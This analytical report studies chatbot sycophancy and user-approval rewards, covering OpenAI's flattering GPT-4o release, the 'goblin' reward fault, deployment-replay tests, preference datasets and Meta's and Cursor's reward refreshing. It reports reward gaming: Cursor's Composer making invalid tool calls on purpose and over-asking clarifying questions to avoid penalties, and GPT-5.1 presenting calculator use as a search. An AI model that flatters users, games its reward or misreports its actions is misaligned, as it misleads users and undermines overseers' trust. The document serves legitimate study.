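A chatbot can be warm without flattering its users. The acceptable reply to the haiku in OpenAI's Model Spec was almost as friendly as the unacceptable one. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI took users' fondness for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" into account in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. These settings let people choose a friendly tone without making it the default for everyone else, but they also require OpenAI to train and check several styles.

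In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. Some of them begged Altman to keep it, and others set up their own versions through the API. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had kept it only for paying customers, and most of those who were attached to it in August could no longer choose it.

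### The goblin reward

One of the personalities produced a new reward fault. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, but this did not look alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further at the time.

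Mentions of creatures such as goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". These users received 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

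The comparison measures g in the formula for the lead, but for goblin mentions instead of flattery. OpenAI could run the same audit for flattery on each reward signal before training a model on the combined reward. The goblin account is much better evidence of how a reward shaped a model than anything OpenAI published about HH, partly because a single word is easy to count.

The tic also spread beyond the Nerdy personality that OpenAI had rewarded for it. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to transfer between the two conditions and describes a loop that can strengthen it. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. Engineers then reuse the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to repeat it. OpenAI found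 many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI took about four months to trace the fault, from the first clear sign in November to the link with the Nerdy personality in March. It retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy option. Staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction against it.

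Unlike HH's flattery, the goblins were harmless and easy to overlook, so nobody had a reason to investigate them urgently. A mild form of flattery could last as long as the goblins did. The episode also shows that correcting a reward does not immediately correct the models, because the next model may already be in training and its training examples may still reflect the old reward. Refreshing the reward more often would help little if OpenAI took four months to notice a fault in it, or kept training on text that the faulty reward had shaped.

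### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has since developed a test that might catch such habits before users do. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, removes identifying details, and has the candidate model write its own version of the assistant's reply. AI graders count unwanted behaviours in the new replies, and another automated check looks for problems that nobody has listed yet. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to check its forecast.

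The test avoids several weaknesses of the checks that HH passed. It uses real user prompts with the earlier conversation attached, so nobody has to invent users. Models also seem unable to tell that it is a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of those in traditional tests.

In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked the forecasts for four releases on about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of some prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who worked on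 the paper's research, had earlier run the experiment with simulated thumbs clicks.

For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot, but less accurate on most of those that stayed about the same. They missed on the two categories closest to the harms of April 2025.

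| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The replays forecast a slight improvement in both, but both got worse, emotional reliance by a factor of about 2.5. One possible reason is that a replay changes only one reply. The user's earlier messages responded to the old model, so they cannot reflect any dependence that the new model would have built up over many turns. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as web searches that return different results. Their explanation may well be right for most behaviours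 but incomplete for emotional reliance.

Flattery like HH's should be easier to forecast, since it is common and usually visible in a single reply. If GG had flattered in 10% of replies and HH in 20%, replaying about 200 conversations with each would have detected the difference 80% of the time. However, the graders would need to know what to look for, and sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours the paper tracks. The automated search for unlisted problems might still have found it. In a retrospective test, that search found that GPT-5.1 was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

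### Sycophancy in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's later reports did not consistently include the sycophancy score published at GPT-5's launch. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March for a new version of the fast model, has no such score, and neither do the safety sections of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May. Both cards instead report tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. In these tests, a simulated user keeps pushing throughout a conversation, and a violation in any reply counts, not just in the last. They examine the most dangerous consequences of flattery more closely than GPT-5's tests did, but a model could do well on all of them and still praise every business plan it saw.

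GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in offline tests, but OpenAI released it after online experiments showed no increase in bad responses. As with HH, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from live users than to a warning. The evidence was better this time because OpenAI had checked for harmful responses themselves, not for signs that users were pleased. However, its promise to block launches over behaviour doesn't specify how bad an offline result must be to block one.

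The GPT-5.5 card also describes a way of using user feedback that avoids much of the trouble with thumbs-up rewards. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI collects conversations that users have flagged as containing errors, has the new model answer them, and uses an AI grader with web access to check the claims. The user's complaint only selects the question, and the grader decides whether the answer is right, so an answer gains nothing by flattering the user.

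Later system cards continue in this direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has sections on user-flagged cases, a new mental health benchmark and deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, also has a section on a form of deception. Flattery overlaps with deception when the model misrepresents its own assessment, but much unearned praise contains no false statement that a grader could check.

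In October 2026, PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Egy korszak véget ér* described OpenAI as placing more and more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when there is good reason to. How well this has worked is disputed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* covered complaints that the flattery was as bad as ever, but its reporter tested five prompts and reached a different conclusion. Five prompts are too few to refute the complaints, and a score on the same scale as GPT-5's 0.052 would be better evidence than either the complaints or the reporter's tests.

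## Whether newer user feedback would have corrected the flattery

OpenAI added a sycophancy reward to GPT-5's training, but it may have had a simpler option. If the click reward used to train HH had only gone out of date, OpenAI could have collected new clicks on HH's replies and retrained the reward on them, without changing the rest of the training recipe. But if users approve of flattery, the new clicks would have rewarded it again.

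### What each explanation predicts

The clicks behind HH's reward presumably came from conversations with earlier versions of GPT-4o. If those versions seldom praised people extravagantly, the clicks held little information about how users react to such praise, and the reward had to extrapolate from milder cases. The click signal's g (its score for the flattering reply minus its score for the honest one) could then have been positive during training but negative once OpenAI measured it on HH's replies. If the clicks instead reflected a real preference for flattery, g would have stayed positive however recent the clicks were.

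Trial users' preference for HH suggests that g stayed positive. But the A/B test compared whole models, and HH differed from GG in more than flattery. If better answers in science and mathematics had raised the thumbs-up share of clicks by five points while flattery lowered it by two, HH would have won the trial by three points, and a reward retrained on the trial's clicks would still have penalized flattery.

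The complaints after the release suggest that g had turned negative, though they are ambiguous too. In the earlier example, the overall thumbs-up share rose from 80% to 80.4% even though 1% of users were furious, but that assumed everyone clicked equally often. Annoyed people may well click more. If the furious 1% clicked about 1.65 times as often as other users, the share would stay at 80%, and if they clicked twice as often, it would fall to 79.8%. Fresh clicks would then have penalised flattery on average, but the model might still have learned from them to flatter the other 99%, much as the policies that Williams and colleagues trained singled out receptive users.

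Four months later, the loudest complaints were that the less flattering GPT-5 was too cold. If months of use had made most people tired of flattery, one would expect them to have liked GPT-5 more. But the people who complained in August were as self-selected as those who complained in April, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. We therefore can't tell from this episode alone what newer clicks would have rewarded.

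### Agreement in three collections of human choices

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), researchers at Meta examined existing preference data for a preference for responses that agree with the user. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections and kept those in which the user had made a claim. An AI judge decided whether each claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. In a check on 299 examples, the judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

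For each pair of responses, the Meta team checked whether people preferred the more agreeable one. The margin is the share of pairs in which they did minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers, judging as if they had written the request | Visitors to an open website, comparing two models | Annotators in five countries, comparing four replies |
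| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Bai and colleagues released. The Meta team doubts that people generally prefer agreement, because ties are the most common outcome in all three collections and many of the positive margins come from valid claims.

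Excluding ties, which teach a reward model little about agreement, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. For invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin of 23.4% implies a figure of at least 62%, and more if there were many ties. Shapira and colleagues found that, under certain assumptions, a steady 56% preference for the more agreeable response is enough to tilt a reward towards agreement. The Arena figure is higher, but it is an average, and the preference behind it may be far from steady. It still suggests that a modest margin can be enough to tilt a reward.

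Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's visitors are the most like people clicking thumbs-up in ChatGPT, because they ask their own questions, follow no detailed instructions and choose as soon as they have read the answers. Their margin in favour of agreeing with the user rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones, while the crowdworkers' margin fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. The comparison with ChatGPT has limits, because the two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models and the more agreeable one may also be better in other ways. The Meta team also did not train any model on the choices it examined.

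Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response when a moral claim was invalid, so raters do not always prefer agreement. The Meta team attributes part of the contrast with Arena to the task. Arena voters may pick the reply they personally like, whereas Community Alignment annotators take part in a project about differing values and may judge with those values in mind. To reduce the pressure towards agreement, the team recommends recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the mix of claims before training, neither of which depends on the age of the data.

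### Enthusiasm in Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is also useful because its visitors keep voting on new models, so its votes are a user-approval signal that never gets very old. In April 2025, the month of HH's release, the site's operator, LMArena, published an analysis of tone in these votes, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Chen, Chiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and positive ones 55% of the time.

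Longer and better-formatted answers also win more votes, so Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separated tone from length, formatting and emojis. A very positive tone still raised an answer's chance of winning, while a neutral tone lowered it. When they adjusted the rankings for these features, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

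The analysis measures enthusiasm, and an enthusiastic answer can still tell the user that they are wrong. Chen and colleagues also caution that positive answers may simply have been better. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. Using a different measure of tone, *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people prefer slightly less human-like responses overall, although they prefer more human-like ones for greetings. Users seem to like enthusiasm more than a human-like tone.

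### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Experiments can hold the rest of the model fixed, which the A/B test and the Arena votes could not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged their side wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

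Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6–9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. In the live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot made people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users who take flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to click thumbs-down, so collecting newer feedback from them will not correct the flattery.

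People rated the sycophantic replies themselves, so these ratings resemble the fresh clicks that OpenAI would have collected on HH. They do not fully support the idea that judges are most biased when they have a stake in the answer. On a seven-point scale, sycophancy raised quality ratings by 0.46 points when people discussed their own conflicts, but by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined someone else's. The formats differed too much for a clean comparison, but if personal stakes were the main cause, the personal conversations should have shown the larger effect.

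The experiments lacked a neutral chatbot, because participants often read neutral replies as support. Users may therefore have preferred sycophancy to disapproval without preferring it to a balanced answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged the user. All three had the same instructions on tone. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. A reward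 built from such choices would favour sycophancy, although almost half of the participants preferred another chatbot.

### Real thumbs clicks on another chatbot

OpenAI has not published its user ratings, and the closest public evidence comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, and used a model to look for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In such a conversation, Claude might confirm a user's theory that they are being stalked, declare their partner a narcissist, or script an important message word for word. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort someone's beliefs.

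Across topics, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average conversation. Users were rating versions of Claude in use at the time, so old data cannot explain the higher rate.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had occurred. Thumbs-up rates were well below average if the user had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, or had adopted a value judgement that was not really their own. But they stayed above average when the user had come to believe something false. Unlike people who regret a message, people who hold a false belief usually don't know that anything has gone wrong. Newer ratings can therefore correct a reward when users notice the harm before they click. Users would rarely notice in time that a chatbot had wrongly praised a bad business plan, because the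 business usually takes months to fail.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited distorting replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices didn't make distorting replies much more or less common. This resembles OpenAI's description of its own rewards, in which raw clicks favoured agreement and a broader signal restrained it, except that Anthropic's broader signal was roughly neutral.

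Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the ratings could be distorted in ways other than favoring flattery.

### What repeated use changes

Users might still tire of flattery. If so, clicks from the first days after a release would overstate its appeal, and later clicks would correct the error. OpenAI suggested something like this on 29 April, when it said it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Two long trials have since tested this, with different results.

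*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. If the lead kept shrinking at that rate, which the study did not test, it would disappear after about two more weeks.

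Participants were also most drawn to a moderately eager chatbot and liked the most extreme version less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. This is the best experimental support for the view that newer feedback would have helped. But as people enjoyed the eager versions less, they grew sadder about conversations ending. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The fading appeal might therefore have shown up in clicks but not in daily visits.

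Ibrahim and colleagues found no such decline for agreement. In their three-week trial, 1,364 people were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic version consistently felt more understood and found it more helpful, and their sense of being understood grew over time. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), an effect that feedback clicks on a chatbot's replies do not record.

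The trials probably reached different results because they varied different things. Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's manner, while Ibrahim and colleagues kept the manner constant and changed whether it took the user's side. A chummy manner loses its appeal as the novelty wears off, but people seem to go on enjoying agreement. HH combined gushing language with a tendency to validate almost anything, so newer feedback might have reduced the gushing while still rewarding the validation.

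### Where repeated refreshing would settle

A small invented model shows how the click reward could have been both stale and wrong. Let f be the amount of flattery in a reply, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most extravagant), and let users' approval be

a(f) = f − f²

Approval is zero at both ends and highest at f = 0.5, which fits the finding that people like a moderate amount of flattery. Suppose the first clicks come from a model at f = 0.1. Around that point, approval rises by 0.8 for each unit of flattery. A reward model trained only on these clicks may extrapolate the rise and give its highest score to f = 1, where users approve no more than they do with no flattery.

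New user feedback on the overly flattering model would reduce its flattery, because approval falls as flattery rises above 0.5. Below 0.5, however, new feedback increases flattery, so flattery would settle at 0.5 after repeated refreshing even if the developer wanted 0.

This model is consistent with both the A/B test and the backlash. If GG's flattery level was 0.3 and HH's was 0.6, their approval would be 0.21 and 0.24, so HH would win the trial despite being past the peak. Users with less patience for flattery than average would have a lower peak and would complain. Fresh clicks would have brought HH's flattery down only slightly, leaving it well above GG's. The curve is a guess, and real users differ in more ways than one number can capture. But it shows that users' clicks might not have restored honesty even if HH had overshot the peak.

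### The best case that the model outpaced its reward

The argument about delay is stronger when applied to the primary reward signal and the release tests than to user feedback. Both stayed much the same while OpenAI changed other parts of the process. OpenAI describes the primary reward signal as its counterweight to sycophancy, so on this account it should have reconsidered that signal each time it changed something else.

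Memory is a good example. The Meta team placed a short user profile before each question and compared the answers with those given without one. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points and by 21 in GPT-4o mini, a small relative of ChatGPT's default model. The profiles described invented people, and real memories may contain less detail. Still, a safeguard against flattery that was strong enough for a chatbot without memories may be too weak for one that stores its user's preferences.

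People had also started using ChatGPT differently. OpenAI wrote that they had begun to rely on it for "deeply personal advice", which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier, and admitted that this use had not been a primary focus. A reward mix that worked well when more people wanted help with code or facts could become harmful without any change in its weights, because the model had a chance to flatter users in more conversations.

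The primary signal itself may also have been stale. If OpenAI had trained it on comparisons of older responses, it may have failed to recognise newer, subtler kinds of flattery. Fresh judgements from trained raters could then have repaired it, as new comparisons improved Anthropic's preference models. OpenAI has not said when it last updated the primary signal, and it describes the signal as having lost influence, not accuracy.

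These are good reasons to think that OpenAI's safeguards lagged behind its model, but not to expect that newer clicks would have helped, since a click reward was one of the things the counterweight had to restrain. Newer clicks might even have made matters worse. In the Claude data, the share of rated conversations on the topics with the highest potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. If ChatGPT's conversations shifted in the same way, a newer batch of clicks would include more from conversations about personal quarrels and moral questions, where Arena voters most rewarded agreement with a mistaken user.

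### How strong the evidence is

The evidence suggests that the clicks accurately measured users' approval, which was the wrong thing to measure. The odds are perhaps four to one that retraining the reward on fresh clicks, with nothing else changed, would have left OpenAI with a model that still flattered people too much. The odds are closer to even that it would have toned down HH's most extravagant language. Much of the evidence comes from paid participants and users of other chatbots, and the two long trials lasted only three and four weeks. But the experiments by Cheng and Ibrahim and their colleagues and Anthropic's thumbs data both show that people reward being told they are right, and neither uses old judgements to assess a newer model.

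OpenAI could replace this estimate with a measurement. Graders who didn't know which model wrote each reply could label rated replies from HH and GG as flattering or not, and OpenAI could compare the thumbs-up shares of flattering and non-flattering replies within each kind of question. Detecting a difference between 80% and 82% would take about 6,000 clicks on each kind of reply, far fewer than ChatGPT's users must have supplied in those five days. Splitting the clicks by how long each person had been using HH would also show whether approval was already fading. OpenAI has published neither the clicks nor any such analysis.

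## What refreshing user-approval rewards at different speeds has done

OpenAI has not released its click data, but other developers have described refreshing their rewards much more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Meta refreshed them every few weeks for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Cursor, which makes a code editor, refreshes them every few hours. Several research groups have also compared refresh schedules in simulations.

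### Meta's reward models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's characters, built between March 2024 and March 2025. After the public launch in July 2024, new versions came out 19 to 41 days apart. In each cycle, Meta sampled users' conversations with the current version, and trained annotators compared alternative replies by how engaging they were. Meta added these comparisons to the older ones, retrained its reward models, and used those models to train the next version. A seven-day A/B test then compared the new version with the one in service.

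The table gives the accuracy of four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply the annotator chose, so random guessing would get 0.5.

| Reward model's newest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
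| 18 October 2024 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November 2024 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December 2024 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

On existing conversations, the September model scored 0.725 on its own batch but only 0.572 on October's, which came 25 days later, so it lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Annotators also chatted with the characters and chose between two replies at each turn. On those chats, the September model's accuracy fell from 0.608 to 0.503, which is no better than guessing.

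This does not establish that the reward went out of date in under a month, because the batches differed in more than the policy. Meta changed some of the questions it asked annotators as the product developed, and it produced the alternative replies in more than one way. If the changing policy had been the main cause, the September model should have done worse on each later batch, but it scored 0.575 in December, about the same as in October, although Meta had released two new versions in between. Each batch may have had peculiarities that a reward model could learn only by training on it. The scores are also based on annotators' preferences, so they do not show how quickly a model of users' clicks would go out of date.

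Refreshing at least did not make the reward models lose what they had already learned. The December model scored 0.742 on the September batch, slightly higher than the September model. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotators' guidelines almost constant, which meant that new data rarely contradicted the old.

They also found that a single annotator's choice is a poor test of a reward model. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair. A trained reward model matched the choice of one randomly picked annotator 59–60% of the time, compared with 59% for an untrained model. On the pairs where all three agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%. A developer who uses single judgements to check whether a reward model has gone stale could easily miss a real decline of a few points.

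Meta's best evidence for freshness comes from varying the prompts. Meta ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, people who used the characters at all engaged 10.6% more with the model trained on recent conversations. Only the prompts differed, so this comparison is much cleaner than the accuracy table. However, the test measured engagement, and a model that had become better at flattering people might have scored just as well.

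### The version that overshot

In the A/B test of Meta's version 12, released on 25 November 2024, engagement depth (how much people used the characters, among those who used them at all) fell by 2.9%, give or take 2.7 points. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people took part, did not change. Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, the highest rate of any version, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testing.

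Nie and colleagues conclude that they trained too hard against the reward model, until the policy was producing replies that the reward model could not score accurately. The newest batch of comparisons was only a week old at the time. If Meta had used it, the reward model was about as fresh as the cycle allowed, and the policy still moved beyond what it could score. This fits the formula from Gao and colleagues, which depends on how far the policy moves between refreshes, not on how much time passes.

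Meta then set a ceiling of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal. Its own figures only weakly support this ceiling, since two versions that exceeded it also increased engagement. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% on users' conversations and increased engagement depth by 18.2%. Version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version (8.8%). The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version after the launch. Anthropic saw a similar warning in 2022, when the preference model it was training against began to score the policy higher than a held-out preference model did. Still, one failure is too few to set a threshold for either measure.

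Meta could notice this failure because it lowered engagement, which Meta was trying to increase. A version that held people's attention by flattering them would have passed Meta's A/B test, as HH passed OpenAI's. Nie and colleagues list about a dozen measures of the replies, from length to preachiness, but none of sycophancy. They count the rise in replies with a positive sentiment, from 47% to 63% over the first eight versions, as an improvement. Some of that rise may be harmless warmth, but the figure doesn't separate warmth from flattery.

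### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Meta also trained smaller models to predict what users would do after a reply, including whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Predictions of these two reactions agreed well with the main reward model. But Nie and colleagues chose not to use any of these smaller models as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for reasons that apply equally to ChatGPT's clicks.

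Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it on the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs scores long answers above useful questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the two sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes. The model then learns to score flattery highly, which Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies a lot between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model can predict clicks by recognising the activity, without judging the reply. The predictions also depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

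Newer clicks would have the same biases, since these come from how people use the button. Meta therefore kept the thumbs model in a more limited role, using its predictions as one of the scores for ranking candidate replies when building fine-tuning examples. This still favours replies users like, but picking the best of k can make any particular reply at most k times as common among the examples, whereas reinforcement learning can keep increasing its probability for as long as training continues.

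A model may also keep a habit after the reward is corrected, as Meta found when it tried to reduce emojis. Meta removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them could not raise the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the policy was imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Meta solved this by cleaning the prompts as well. Flattery could persist in the same way. If OpenAI had trained on fresh conversations with HH, the prompts would have contained HH's own praise, and the next model might have copied it even under a better reward.

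### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor first tried fast updating on Tab, a feature that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Speed matters because the standard training method assumes that the rewarded actions came from the current version of the model, so each update makes the existing data out of date.

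They illustrate the reward with a simple version. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. With an acceptance probability of p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by speaking up only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but it has the same purpose. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

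Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for regressions before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. But whether an edit survives is a better signal than a thumbs-up, because programmers usually delete code that doesn't work.

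Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. In one, it made invalid tool calls (malformed requests to read a file or run a command) on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor had been discarding every example that contained such a call, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. For illustration, suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. An honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below half, while a broken call always earns zero. In Tab, Cursor had deliberately given silence a reward of zero so that the model would hold back, but in Composer the same incentive was accidental. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

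The other exploit was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which is often the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the task. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Meta's thumbs model was biased against clarifying questions, which suggests that a reward based on user behaviour can easily encourage too many or too few of them.

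The data behind both exploits were only hours old, so the rewards were wrong rather than stale. More data under the same rules would have reinforced the habits. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain and each exploit works like a bug report. They add the condition that the reward "truly captures what users want". Programmers notice when an agent stops editing their code, but people have much less reason to complain about unearned praise, so the argument doesn't apply to flattery.

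### Comparing schedules in simulation

Neither company compared a fast schedule with a slow one while keeping everything else the same. Google DeepMind did so in simulation. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two responses for each. They tested four schedules:

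| Schedule | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the choices on the starting policy's responses |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices, retraining both from the beginning |
| Online | After every 64 choices, adjusting both slightly |
| Online with selection | As online, but asking about the pairs on which the reward model is least certain |

All three faster schedules beat offline training. Online training with selection did best, needing fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Part of this tenfold saving came from asking more informative questions, so the figure overstates the benefit of speed alone. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic updating works better as the period shrinks but takes more computation, because every round repeats the training. Online updating avoids this repetition but used to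 be unstable, with performance rising for a while and then collapsing. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

The experiment cannot show what fast updating does to flattery because it used a simulated rater in place of people. The rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It made all the preference choices in training and also graded the finished policies, so by design there was no gap between what the developer wanted and what the rater rewarded. If the rater favored flattery, a flattering policy would have received a better grade, and the most efficient schedule would have reached that policy with a tenth of the data. The rater also judged each response immediately, without seeing the results of following its advice.

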